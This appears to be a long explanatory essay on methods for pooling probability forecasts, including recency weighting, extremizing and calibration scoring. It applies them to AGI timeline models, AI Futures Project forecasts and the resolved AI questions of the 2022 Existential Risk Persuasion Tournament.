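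Discounting old forecasts matters most after sudden news. Suppose 100 people give an event a 20% chance, then news breaks and 20 of them move to 60% while the others haven't logged in. The simple average of all 100 forecasts is 28%, while the average of only the new forecasts is 60%.

Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that the Good Judgment Project beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Those gains also include the effects of training and teamwork, so they do not measure the value of the weights alone.

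### Extremizing

The project's last step was to extremize the pooled probability p with the formula

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

which raises the odds to the power a. With a = 1 nothing changes. With a = 2, a pool of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84%, and a pool of 30% becomes 16%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for this in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A forecaster who overstates those odds by a factor of four says 98.7%, and one who understates them by the same factor says 82.6%. Their errors in odds are equal and opposite, but their probabilities average 90.7%, which is below 95%. Taking the median or the geometric mean of odds avoids this problem.

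The second reason, which applies to every kind of average, is that forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. A simple model shows how far to correct for this. Let N forecasters start at 50% and arrive at the same odds, with a share h of each one's log odds coming from evidence that all of them have seen. The pool should count the shared evidence once and the private evidence N times, so the right exponent is

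a = h + N(1 − h).

If 20 forecasters share all their evidence, a is 1. If they share 95% of it, a is 1.95, and if they share 90%, a is 2.9. A small change in the shared fraction h therefore has a large effect on a, and nobody can observe h directly. The project could instead choose the value of a that would have worked best on questions that had already closed.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested the method in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts from over 1,300 people on 69 events. For each event, they took the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raised it to a fitted power. This was more accurate than several widely used ways of pooling. Since the method fits only one number, it has little room to overfit, unlike the economic pools that estimate a weight for every forecaster.

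Extremizing improves a pool's expected Brier score only if the pool is underconfident. In the example above, changing 70% to 84% improves the score if such events happen more than 77% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If they happen 70% of the time, as the original pool implied, extremizing makes the score worse.

### Polls against prediction markets

The tournament also compared these polls with prediction markets. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. They were randomly assigned to a market or to a poll that they answered alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. Once the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and extremized the result,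 the team polls beat the market. Their lead was largest at the start of long-running questions.

A market gives more influence to traders who stake more money, and its price moves as soon as anyone trades on news. A simple average of poll forecasts does neither, but the poll can get similar effects by weighting forecasters by past accuracy and discounting older forecasts. A fair comparison between a market and a survey of AI experts should therefore combine the survey's answers with a better method than a simple average. It would also need a survey that people update, since most AI surveys collect only one answer per person and so have no older answers to discount.

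The choice of forecasters affected accuracy more than the choice between prediction markets and team polls. In *Crowd prediction systems* (2024), Atanasov and colleagues compared large crowds with small groups of top forecasters in both formats. The small groups were more accurate in both, and the difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant.

### Skill from the old regime in a new one

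Test questions from before a break in the trend favor experts who understood the old trend. Suppose ten questions ask how far various AI benchmarks rose last year, when the old trend still held. For one expert, 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four ranges, from lowest to highest. Another expert expected faster growth, so the true answers fall in that expert's lower ranges, at 2, 8, 0 and 0. Their calibration scores are 0.68 and 0.002. If their information scores are equal, the second expert gets 0.3% of the weight, or none with a cut-off at 0.05. If growth then speeds up, the pool will have given little or no weight to the expert who expected it.

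The second expert was wrong about last year and should lose some weight. But the calibration score counts the ten misses as ten independent pieces of evidence, when they all came from one mistaken belief about growth. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated test questions that depended on a common cause. The standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and growth, 18 to 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, then no matter how many are added, together they contain no more information than about 15 independent ones.

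One correction is to reduce N in the formula for T to the effective number of questions. If the ten benchmark questions carry as much information as five independent ones, the two calibration scores become 0.86 and 0.06. The second expert's weight rises to 7%, and the cut-off does not remove it. If the trend broke during the test year, the correction also limits how much weight the optimist gains from one correct bet and how much the other experts lose from one shared surprise.

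The Good Judgment Project's weights have a similar weakness. Its superforecasters earned their status mostly on short-term geopolitical questions, and they later underestimated AI progress. Satopää and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, found that a reduction in random error accounted for much of the improvement from training, teamwork and the selection of top forecasters. Averaging already removes random error from a large pool, and selecting steadier forecasters does little to correct an error that everyone shares. Giving more weight to forecasters who update often helps a pool follow a break once news of it arrives. But a forecaster who correctly responds to a break with one large revision looks unskilled by the usual signs.

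Extremizing makes a shared error worse, because it multiplies the error in log odds by the exponent a. Suppose everyone extends the old trend and gives a 10% chance to a milestone that would require faster growth. With a = 2, the pool falls to 1.2%. If the milestone arrives, the Brier score rises from 0.81 to 0.98, and the logarithmic score from 2.3 to 4.4. The forecasters agree because they use the same trend line, so h and the right exponent are both close to 1. An exponent tuned on ordinary questions would not reflect that.

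The formula can also push the combined forecast in the wrong direction, because it assumes that everyone started from 50%. Breaks are rare, so two forecasters might each start from a 5% chance that a trend has broken, find independent evidence of a break, and move to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4.75, so together they raise the odds from 1/19 to 1.19, a probability of 54%. Any average of the two forecasts is 20%, and extremizing it with a = 2 lowers it to 6%. Anyone pooling forecasts of a break should therefore measure each forecast against the starting rate, and count as separate only the evidence that forecasters did not share.

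## Dates for human-level AI: mixing models with judgement

Forecasts of human-level AI come from explicit models and from people's judgement. In 2023, the research group Epoch AI reviewed ten such forecasts and pooled each kind separately. The median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. The two kinds are hard to separate, though, because people choose the models' inputs, and those giving judgements read the models before they answer.

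### Epoch AI's two pools

Some of the ten forecasts were about transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Others were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can. Epoch pooled them as if they described the same event, but warned that the events were not quite the same.

Two of the five models are based on specific technical trends. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using the human brain and evolution as guides, and projects when a developer could afford it. Another model estimates when scientists could scan and simulate a whole brain. The other three take an outside view, relying on broad historical rates, such as how often the economy has moved to a much faster mode of growth.

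The judgements came from a survey of 738 machine learning researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, and two individuals, Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Eight Epoch staff members weighted each model by how likely its assumptions were to be right, and each judgement by how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated.

| Forecast | Average weight | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 | Median |
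|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Insights | 0.03 | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Models, pooled | | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
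| Cotra's own view | 0.17 | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky's own view | 0.12 | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| Researcher survey | 0.08 | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Judgements, pooled | | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Epoch combined the models with a linear pool, treating each weight as the probability that the model's assumptions hold:

P(arrival) = P(assumptions 1) × P(arrival given assumptions 1) + … + P(assumptions 5) × P(arrival given assumptions 5).

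It combined the judgements using the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had already tried to take everything into account. It also combined the individual forecasts of Samotsvety's eight members this way, and the results differed slightly from the team's own.

### Why the pools were 44 years apart

Nearly half the models' weight went to outside-view models, which put much of their probability centuries away. The semi-informative priors model does this because it treats each year of AI research so far as a failed trial, and each failure lowers the chance of success in the next year. If the chance in the first year was p, the chance in the next year after n failures is 1/(n + 1/p). Suppose p was 1 in 300 and research began in 1956. After 64 failures, the yearly chance in 2020 is 1 in 364, and the chance of success within the following 16 years is 4%. More computing power or more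 researchers can count as extra trials, but the model still counts a striking new AI system as a failure if it falls short of the milestone.

People making judgements could react to such systems, and Epoch thought most of them were extending recent progress in machine learning. Their forecasts also overlapped with the models and with one another. Cotra got her personal forecast by updating the inputs to her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the table. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, had a median of 2060 in 2021, which he described as roughly the same as Karnofsky's. Averaging the two pools' medians to get 2067 would therefore count some of the models twice.

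The judgements agreed well enough that the pooling rule hardly mattered, and a linear pool would also have given a 57% chance by 2050. For the models, the rule could move the median by half a century. The weighted median of their dates lies between 2052 and 2064, the linear pool's median is 2089, and the weighted average of their medians is later than 2101. The weights mattered too, as the figures in the table imply a 41% chance by 2050 with the weights of the staff member who most favoured biological anchors, and 16% with those of the member who least favoured it.

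Epoch's formula also assumes that exactly one set of assumptions is true, but two routes to the same end can both succeed. If training an AI and emulating a brain are independent routes, the probability that at least one has succeeded is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂).

For 2100, this gives 1 − 0.22 × 0.12 = 97%, while the equal-weight average of the two models is 83%. A constant weight also cannot represent how the routes interact over time. For example, brain emulation adds almost nothing before 2030, but it could matter a lot in 2080 if every other route had failed by then. The formula for separate routes does not apply to the outside-view models, because their historical rates already cover any route.

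The judgements have since moved further from the models' 2089. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that Metaculus's median for AGI was 2033 in February 2026. But forecasts from models with similar designs to Cotra's have also moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the Full Takeoff Model, a successor to biological anchors, originally gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than its designer expected, and with the new data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

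### One model with three sets of inputs

Because such models are sensitive to their inputs, forecasters can test how much of a model's date comes from judgement. In May 2023, Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model that estimates how much computation an AI would need before its output became hard to tell from a human expert's. It then projects when a developer would spend enough to reach that level. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* describes the parameter estimates as "illustrative and highly speculative guesses".

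Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept the model's structure but replaced some inputs with forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The ranges below are 80% intervals for Epoch, and run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th for the other two groups.

| | Epoch's inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
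| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $60 million (2024) | $35 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Model's median for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Group's own answer for 2070 | not asked | 16% | 3.75% |

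Spending growth explained more of the 29-year range than any other input. Over ten years, spending grows 19- to 660-fold in Epoch's range, but only 1.9- to 2.8-fold in the superforecasters' range. Some tournament teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years, or that it was getting harder for the industry to raise money. The model converts these judgements about business into dates for human-level AI.

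The three medians aren't independent forecasts, because every run uses the same estimate of the computation required. But running the model three times shows what the groups disagree about, and a forecaster can check spending on training runs within a year or two.

In the last two rows, the probability the superforecasters gave when asked directly is about one fourteenth of what the model produced from their own inputs. Part of the gap may come from the definition, since the survey question required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year. The rest means either that they doubted the model or that they had not worked out what their inputs implied. A pool should not include both numbers as if they came from different people.

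### The AI Futures Project's first models

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published enough versions of its model to show which changes move its forecast dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that does all the coding of a leading AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. It uses two models. The first extends the trend in METR's time horizon. The second estimates when AI will reach a top score on a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps to real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own inputs for the second model. The table gives the median dates as forecast in April 2025.

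| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | not run |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Own forecast, after adjustments | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The same benchmarks-and-gaps model gave dates five years apart because the sizes of most gaps were guesses. For the gap of learning to work without outside feedback, Jurkovic's median was 3 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Lifland's was 6 and FutureSearch's was 18. Time horizon was the largest gap for both Lifland and Jurkovic, so their two models were partly bound to agree.

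In the time horizon model, an assumption about the shape of the trend hid a large disagreement. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland thought 10 years. From the 15-minute horizon of early 2025, that is about 10 doublings against 16. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, Jurkovic's requirement takes 45 months and Lifland's takes 73. But both forecasters gave substantial probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

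4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months,

which is 29 months for Jurkovic's requirement and 37 for Lifland's. Even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 45 months. These figures leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research, which shortens them further.

Corrections in May 2025 moved Lifland's medians from the two models to 2029 and 2030. The team later found a programming error in how the benchmarks-and-gaps model calculated the amount by which AI speeds up research. In one case, AI should have made research 1.87 times as fast halfway to the milestone, but the code used 3.06. The error had made the model's median about nine months too early.

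### New equations and new data

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models. With Lifland's median inputs, the old time horizon model with accelerating growth had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. The team divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

- 2 years came from a smaller effect of AI on AI research before the milestone. The old model had ignored the fact that improvements get harder to find.
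- 1 year came from counting the computing power needed for experiments, where the old model counted only labour.
- 1 year came from lower projections of companies' computing power and research staff.
- 1 year came from updated parameters, including 0.6 years because the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected.

Measured AI capability therefore accounted for little more than half a year of the five-year shift. The team said its modelling improvements had changed its views more than new evidence had. Anyone pooling forecasts who treated the old and new dates as a forecaster's response to news would misread them, because the course of AI progress had hardly changed.

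The next revision instead moved the dates earlier, mostly because of new data. By then the team was forecasting an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that judgement alone moves the milestone about six months earlier.

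### Three anchors in one model

By August 2026, the team wanted an alternative to the time horizon because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The other is the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

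A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time left is

5 × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The current value is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 would delay the date to spring 2030.

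All three anchors gave similar dates, but these dates are only partly independent. Kokotajlo described them as independent and took their agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. Each anchor estimates the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) that an automated coder requires. The rest of the model, which all three share, then projects when a company will have that much. If effective compute grew half as fast as projected, all three dates would be later. The same people also chose the inputs for every anchor, and they acknowledged that they might have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

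Each forecaster mixed the three anchors using personal weights and then adjusted the result by judgement.

| August 2026 forecast of an automated coder | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier, partly because events were following the project's *AI 2027* scenario at about three quarters of its pace. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when he forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 although a model gave December 2028, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. The three forecasters share a model and nearly all their data, yet their medians differ by more than two years, so most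 of the remaining disagreement is about judgement. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again in November 2026, toward an intelligence explosion in 2027.

### A scored comparison from energy technology

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, but researchers have tested expert forecasts against model forecasts for the cost of energy technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared actual costs in 2019 with forecasts made up to ten years earlier. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water.

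The models did better overall. Their 5%–95% ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six, probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector and broke the trend. Averaging experts with models would not have removed this shared error. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers also warned against concluding that models are better in general, since they had compared only a few technologies and those were related.

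Experts may do better when asked for inputs to a model rather than the final number. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit has to be customized. A model then converts the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. In tests on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. The equivalent for AI would be to ask engineers how much time AI saves them on particular tasks, then use a model to estimate the date of full automation from their answers.

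The energy models also show how two methods can look separate while resting on one condition. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, x, and the generalized form of Moore's law predicts it from time, t:

Wright: cost = A × x^(−b). Moore: cost = B × e^(−mt).

If production grows exponentially, as x = Ce^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = AC^(−b) × e^(−bgt). This is Moore's law, with cost falling exponentially at rate m = bg. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best and Moore's was close behind, because production tended to grow exponentially. The agreement between the two laws is therefore weak evidence that either will still forecast well if that growth changes.

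Suppose cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, and cumulative production has been doubling every two years. Both laws predict that cost will be 51% of today's level in six years. If cumulative production starts doubling every year instead, Wright's law predicts 26%, while Moore's law still predicts 51%. A forecaster who applies Wright's law but expects production to keep its old pace will also predict 51%.

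### How to count models that share an assumption

An equal-weight average partly double-counts models that share an assumption. Suppose three models rest on the same projection of effective compute and give 70%, 75% and 80% for a milestone by 2030. A fourth, based on other evidence, gives 25%. The average is 62.5%, and adding another variant of the first three at 75% would raise it to 65% without any new evidence.

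Grouping the models by their shared assumption and averaging within each group first gives (75 + 25)/2 = 50%, however many variants there are. This counts the variants as a single forecast, which gives them slightly too little weight if they also contain some separate evidence. The formula for the effective number of forecasts, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), can give them more weight without counting each as a full forecast. If the errors of the three similar models (N = 3) have a correlation of r = 0.8, the group counts as 1.15 forecasts and the fourth model as one, and the pool is 52%. The correlation is a guess, but here any value from 0.5 to 1 keeps the result between 50% and 55%.

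Grouping corrects the weights, but only a mixture over regimes allows for the shared assumption failing. Halstead made an adjustment of this kind in August 2026, when he thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. That is equivalent to a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, if the probability in that case would be only 20%:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

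To find out which models belong in one group, a forecaster can change a suspected shared assumption and rerun them all. Halving the growth of effective compute would delay the dates from all three of the AI Futures Project's anchors. It would not directly affect another calculation the project published in December 2025, which extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies. That revenue was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, a rate at which it would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031. But a fall in investment could slow the growth of both revenue and computing power, so the two methods should not count as fully independent.

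## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: scored forecasts of AI progress

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, but contests in 2021 and 2022 collected shorter-range forecasts of AI progress that have since resolved. Forecasters in both contests mostly underestimated progress in language models and mathematics. The second contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), asked experts and superforecasters the same questions, and weighting the two groups differently would have changed the pooled forecasts surprisingly little.

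### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in each of the next three years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts, and competed for $5,000 in prizes per question. For 2022 they predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on recognizing images altered to fool the AI.

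The size of the MATH error depended partly on timing. The 50.3% score came out on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the record would have been about 7% and the forecast slightly too high. But Samotsvety, the team whose AGI dates Epoch AI later pooled, also underestimated progress over a longer period. Steinhardt had paid them about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and the 2022 result was already at around the 75th percentile of their forecast.

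Trend extrapolation would have helped little in 2021, because MATH was too new to have a trend. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at other new benchmarks. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. By mid-2022 MATH had a trend, but it was misleading. Extending the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% at the same rate in log odds gives about 95% for June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023).

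### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), each superforecaster team then merged with an expert team, and everyone could argue and revise their forecasts again.

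The organizers could not pay for accuracy on questions about 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) explains that for long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about a distant question, but if the whole panel has missed a trend break, it rewards the people who best predict the panel's mistaken forecast.

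The discussions brought the two sides no closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) says that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds. On the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median estimates fell by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. The rise may be noise, since only nine AI experts answered. The superforecasters' convergence matters more for pooling because, if they moved toward one another without new evidence, their errors became more correlated, and their pool held less information than the same number of independent forecasts would.

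The experts were also a self-selected group. A comment on the announcement gives their dropout rate as 51%, against 19% for superforecasters.

### The AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four AI measures. The third measure, QuALITY, tests understanding of long texts.

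| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

How strongly this counts against the superforecasters depends on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were fully independent, the probability of all four was the product of the individual probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 500 for experts, and the evidence favours the experts by a factor of 65. If instead a single cause drove all four, so that an AI good enough for Olympiad gold was certain to reach the other three scores, the probability of all four was the probability of gold. That was 1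 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts, which reduces the factor to 3.7.

The second case is probably closer to the truth. Three of the four measures are language models' test scores, and one better model can raise all three at once. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the four would contain about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

The groups' forecasts may have differed partly because some forecasters had read more recent news. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, although a model called Minerva reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard of Minerva in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts but still ended below the experts, whose median was 80%.

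In mid-2023 Steinhardt ranked the forecasters he could compare on MATH and MMLU. He placed the Metaculus crowd first, about level with himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. The ranking covers only two benchmarks, and he had to judge the XPT's forecasts for 2024 against newer Metaculus forecasts because the results were not yet known.

The participants also expected AI spending to grow more slowly than past trends implied, which was the main reason their inputs gave such late dates in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, both groups' 90% intervals for that growth lay entirely below the 80% interval Epoch got by extending the trend.

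However, forecasters do not underestimate every kind of AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, published an analysis of an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus that checked where each outcome fell in the crowd's predicted distribution. If the crowd had generally expected too little progress, the outcomes would have clustered near the top. Across all the questions, they were spread about evenly, so the analysis found no evidence of bias in either direction.

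### What pooling gained, and the two simple algorithms

Over all 38 questions, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, and calculating it didn't require identifying the good forecasters. If accuracy followed a bell curve, that improvement would be the difference between a typical participant and one at the 84th percentile.

The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm but did not beat trend extrapolation. One reason is that many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on both.

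This makes trend extrapolation a useful benchmark for any AI panel, and it is easy to add to the pool. The result does not show that judgement is useless when a trend breaks, because it is averaged over mostly questions where nothing unusual happened and is weak evidence about the few where something did. Good average scores for COVID-19 forecasts similarly hid part of the misses at the start of each wave.

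Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about all of these technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

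Opposite errors like these help explain why the groups' overall accuracy was so similar. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

### What different weights would have done

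The Olympiad question is a fair test of weighting because it resolved in July 2025, after the benchmark questions for 2024. Suppose someone had combined the two groups' 2022 forecasts of it in a linear pool, using only what was known by early 2025.

Weighting the two groups equally gives (2.3 + 8.6)/2 = 5.5%. Weighting each person equally gives a lower figure, because there were fewer AI experts than superforecasters. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts forecast the date of advanced AI. If the mix was the same for this question, the experts would have about a fifth of the weight, and the pooled forecast would be 3.6%.

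Because the groups were so similar in overall accuracy, weights based on it would have been nearly equal. Even a 60–40 split, in either direction, keeps the pooled forecast between 4.8% and 6.1%.

Weighting the two groups by AI accuracy alone means starting each at one half and multiplying its weight by the probability it gave to each benchmark result. This is the fixed-share rule with the logarithmic score and no sharing. If the three results count as independent, the experts' weight rises to 95%. If they all had one cause, only the result each group thought least likely counts toward its weight, and the experts get 75%.

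| Weighting rule | Weight on AI experts | Pooled probability of Olympiad gold |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters only | 0% | 2.3% |
| Equal weight per person | about 20% | 3.6% |
| Equal weight per group | 50% | 5.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 40–60% | 4.8–6.1% |
| AI accuracy, benchmarks as one piece of evidence | 75% | 7.0% |
| AI accuracy, benchmarks as three | 95% | 8.3% |
| AI experts only | 100% | 8.6% |

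AI-specific weights do best, and they move the pooled forecast in the right direction before the outcome is known. But the event happened, and no weighted average of the two groups' forecasts can exceed 8.6%, so the Brier score falls only from 0.89 with equal group weights to 0.84 with the highest AI-based weight. Extremizing would have done worse than any of the weighting rules, because with an exponent of 2 it lowers a 5.5% forecast to 0.3%.

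Getting above 8.6% required a judgement that neither group's number contained. Suppose that in October 2022 someone had put a 25% chance on mathematical ability having started to improve much faster, and a 40% chance on gold by mid-2025 if it had. A mixture over regimes would then have given

0.75 × 5.5% + 0.25 × 40% = 14%.

These inputs are invented, but forecasters did have some evidence for a break at the time. In a written argument, one participant took the 2022 MATH result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The warning applied to AI, and extending it to technology in general would have made the hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts worse.

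### Why short-run accuracy did not separate long-run views

The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI. The organizers had hoped that accurate short-run forecasters would have distinctive views of the distant future, so that a planner would know whom to believe. But the institute found that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various long-run risks, and none of the correlations was significant.

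An outcome can shift weight between two views only if it was more probable under one than the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who worried most about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the original tournament report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the people most and least concerned. If both groups give a benchmark result a 15% chance, seeing that result doesn't help determine which group is right about 2100.

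Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation. People may look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they face little risk of being proved wrong soon. The two kinds of forecast can also be consistent, because the danger from AI depends on more than its test scores. Two people can expect AI to have the same mathematical ability in 2024 and still disagree about whether later systems will have harmful goals, or whether people will keep control of them.

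The long-run answers were also noisy, which weakens any correlation. Hadshar reports that about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. The two extra years probably don't explain the difference.

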